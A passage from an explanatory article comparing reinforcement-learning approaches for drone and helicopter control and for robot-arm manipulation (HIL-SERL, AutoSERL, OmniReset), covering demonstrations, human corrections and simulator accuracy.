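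A more cautious approach is to learn only part of the controller. A conventional drone controller has an inner loop, which keeps the drone's attitude and rotation steady, and an outer loop, which sets the tilt and climb needed to follow a path. Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, replaced only the outer loop. They trained the replacement with PPO in simulation and flew it on a Crazyflie, a very small quadcopter, without further tuning. On figure-of-eight courses, it lagged less and followed the path more accurately than the conventional outer loop, especially at high speed.

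Keeping the inner loop makes the problem easier because the learner doesn't have to stabilise the aircraft. A poor command then sends the drone off course but does not immediately make it tumble. But the Delft team removed the inner loop from MonoRace because it behaves unpredictably when the motors are close to full power. For a delivery drone, keeping a part that engineers already understand may be worth some loss of performance.

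A full-size helicopter can be automated without learning. In April 2026, Boeing announced the first fully automated approach and landing by a CH-47F Chinook, a large military transport with two main rotors. The pilot chooses the landing place, final height, approach angle and starting speed, and the software then flies the aircraft. Boeing's *CH-47F Chinook completes first supervised-autonomy landing in flight tests* (2026) reports more than 150 approaches since January, with an average final position error of less than 1.5 metres.

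Boeing attributes this to control laws that engineers designed around the way pilots naturally fly an approach, with pilots taking part in working groups. Its announcement does not mention reinforcement learning or a controller that learns in flight. Other makers may work differently, and a short announcement would not list every design method, but nothing in it suggests that the aircraft explores. Human expertise entered this controller through discussion with engineers instead of through recordings.

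### Robot arms that start from demonstrations

Researchers still often train robot arms on real hardware, starting from demonstrations. Much of an arm's work involves contact, such as pushing a plug into a socket, and small errors in simulated friction or shape can decide whether the plug goes in. Mistakes are also far less risky with an arm than with a helicopter because an arm can simply stop.

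A well-known system of this kind is HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested on tasks such as assembling a computer motherboard and fitting a timing belt onto pulleys. Training for each task had four stages:

1. A person steers the robot to produce about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A neural network learns to tell them apart, and its verdict becomes the reward.
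2. The person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises, partly by trying random variations, while the person watches and takes over when it gets stuck or is heading for a state it cannot recover from.
4. The person steps in less and less often as the robot improves.

Each policy update in HIL-SERL takes half its data from the robot's own practice and half from stored demonstrations and corrections. Ross and Bagnell had proposed a similar even mixture for fitting a dynamics model, but HIL-SERL learns the value of actions and has no such model. The corrections resemble the expert's labels in DAgger.

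Random exploration on a real robot was tolerable because a conventional controller limited the arm's movements during contact. Luo and colleagues say this controller has to be safe enough for the learner to try random actions. They also warn against a person repeatedly stepping in for long stretches and finishing the task for the robot. The person's success then counts towards the value of the states the robot was in, so the learner overestimates that value.

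After one to two and a half hours of training, or six for the timing belt, the policies succeeded in every test. Programs that copied the same amount of human data had success rates between 2 per cent (for the belt) and 95 per cent (for clipping a cable into place). The learned policies also worked 1.8 times faster on average. The robot therefore went well beyond its demonstrations, though they helped make such short training possible. Luo and colleagues report that training did not damage the delicate motherboard components, but they don't give damage counts for all the tasks.

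The person's attention is the main cost. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the corrections with automatic ones in a system called AutoSERL. It needs a single demonstration, which should keep a safe distance from obstacles. The program then guides the robot by three rules:

- A window moves along the demonstrated path. If the gripper strays more than 2 centimetres from the part of the path inside the window, the program brings it back, unless that would mean returning to a part it has already passed.
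- If the robot makes no progress near the object, the program moves it to a safe point and replays the next piece of the demonstration.
- Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten corrections, the program stops correcting it.

The third rule lets the learner improve on the demonstration. On one task, a person took 99 steps, and the learned path took 54. When the researchers left corrections on throughout a drawer-opening task, performance rose and then fell as the robot came to rely on the corrections.

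AutoSERL trained for between 8 and 45 minutes on each of six tasks, which included inserting a plug and hanging a spoon on a hook. With all corrections turned off, it then succeeded in all 50 attempts at each task. SERL, an older system, had 20 demonstrations, no corrections and the same training time, and it never succeeded on four of the tasks. How a learner uses demonstrations can therefore matter more than how many it has. HIL-SERL also succeeded in all 50 attempts at each task, but it needed longer than AutoSERL on three of them. The spoon task, for example, took it 70 minutes, compared with 35 for AutoSERL.

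These results apply to a narrow range of situations. In the main tests, the objects always started in the same place, and in the insertion tasks the gripper could move only within a space of about 6 by 6 by 17 centimetres. In another experiment, the researchers varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 centimetres, and AutoSERL still did better than SERL. A person also had to mark each attempt as a success or a failure and choose two recovery points on the path. Liu and colleagues give no figures for damage.

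Using a single demonstration has not become standard. *ReF-HIL* (2026), published two months later, describes a method that still starts each task with 20 successful demonstrations and relies on human corrections during practice. Researchers also use corrections to improve large pretrained robot models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several such systems and criticizes them for using reinforcement learning for the whole task, including the parts that need no practice.

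### Learning without demonstrations

OmniReset directly challenges this approach because it uses no demonstrations. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) rely instead on a simulator's ability to start an episode in any state. Before training, a program generates four kinds of starting state: the gripper is far from the object, next to it, holding it in the air, or touching it while it is near its goal, for instance with a peg partly inserted in its hole.

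This helps for the same reason that a guide policy helped Uchendu and colleagues' learner with the lock. A learner that starts near the goal soon finds the last step and can work backwards. A simulator can create these starting states directly, without a guide. OmniReset's learner mastered the states near the goal first, although nobody had ordered the starting states by difficulty.

With OmniReset, the user has to specify only the object, its goal positions and the area where the robot may work. The reward is the same for every task. In simulation, OmniReset clearly outperformed three methods that had 100 demonstrations each. Those methods made some progress when the object always started in nearly the same place, but struggled when it could start anywhere in a 40 by 30 centimetre area.

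The simulated policy knew the exact position of every object, which a real robot does not. The researchers therefore recorded 80,000 of its successful runs as simulated camera images and trained a second policy to copy them. They also measured the friction and delays of the real robot's joints to make the simulator more accurate, and randomly varied the lighting, textures and physical properties. The second policy then ran on the real robot without further training.

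| Task | Policy with exact positions (simulation) | Policy with cameras (simulation) | Policy with cameras (real robot) | Real robot, first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 95% | 55% | 85% | 22% |
| Screwing in a table leg | 94% | 44% | 56% | 44% |
| Inserting a drawer | 90% | 84% | 15% | 6% |

The camera policy's success rate in simulation was much lower than its real one for the peg and much higher for the drawer, so an engineer could not have used it to choose which task was ready for the real robot. MonoRace's simulator also predicted crashes poorly.

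Most of the success in the peg task came from retrying after a failure. Yin and colleagues count this as a strength, and it is one for a robot at a table, where a dropped peg does no harm. For a machine that gets only one attempt, the relevant success rate would be closer to 22 per cent.

For comparison, a program that copied 100 real demonstrations succeeded in only about 2 per cent of attempts at each task. This shows that copying needs far more than 100 demonstrations when the starting positions vary so much. Demonstrations can still serve as a starting point for practice, as they do in HIL-SERL and AutoSERL. The table below compares the three systems, but they performed different tasks, and OmniReset had to handle a much wider range of starting positions than AutoSERL.

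| | HIL-SERL | AutoSERL | OmniReset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations per task | 20 to 30 | 1 | None |
| Practice on the real robot | 1 to 2.5 hours, 6 for one task | 8 to 45 minutes | None |
| Corrections during practice | By a person, fewer over time | Automatic | None |
| Success on the real robot | 100% | 100% | 15 to 85% |
| Damage reported | None to the motherboard parts | No figures | No figures |

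### Inaccurate simulators and missing states

In OmniReset, all the failures of training happen in the simulator, but the trained policy still fails at times on the real robot. The drawer policy failed in about 85 per cent of its real-world attempts. Practice on the real robot would correct such errors, and HIL-SERL and AutoSERL train this way from the start.

An inaccurate simulator is a bigger problem for a helicopter. Making the simulator accurate requires data from real flights. Swift's first policy could collect this data because it flew a small quadcopter whose exact position was measured by motion capture. On a helicopter, the first flight of a policy trained in an uncorrected simulator would be among the most dangerous of the project. A pilot or a trusted controller is still the safer choice for collecting the data, even if the learner does all its later exploring in simulation.

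A goal can also be hard to put into a reward function. Passing gates quickly and putting a peg in a hole are easy to score, so Swift and OmniReset did not need expert demonstrations. The Stanford team could not write down a workable path for a tic-toc, and a faster simulator would not have given them one. A modern learning algorithm might find a path from a simpler reward, but neither the drone races nor the robot tasks tested this.

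Methods that start from demonstrations have trouble with states that no expert showed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that AutoSERL cannot recover well when a task can fail in many ways, because all its guidance comes from one path. Human corrections cover more of these states, but only if the person has time to react. Corrections were impractical when HIL-SERL's robot had to knock a block out of a wooden tower with a whip, so Luo and colleagues relied on 30 demonstrations and the robot's own practice. During a helicopter flip, a person has similarly little time to show the learner a better action, though a safety pilot may still be able to take over.

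Engineers can combine simulated and real experience, as they did for SOOPER's race car, but some states can be missing from both. A racing drone could practise flying on after clipping a gate only if its designers let the simulated flight continue and the simulator correctly modelled flight with a damaged propeller.
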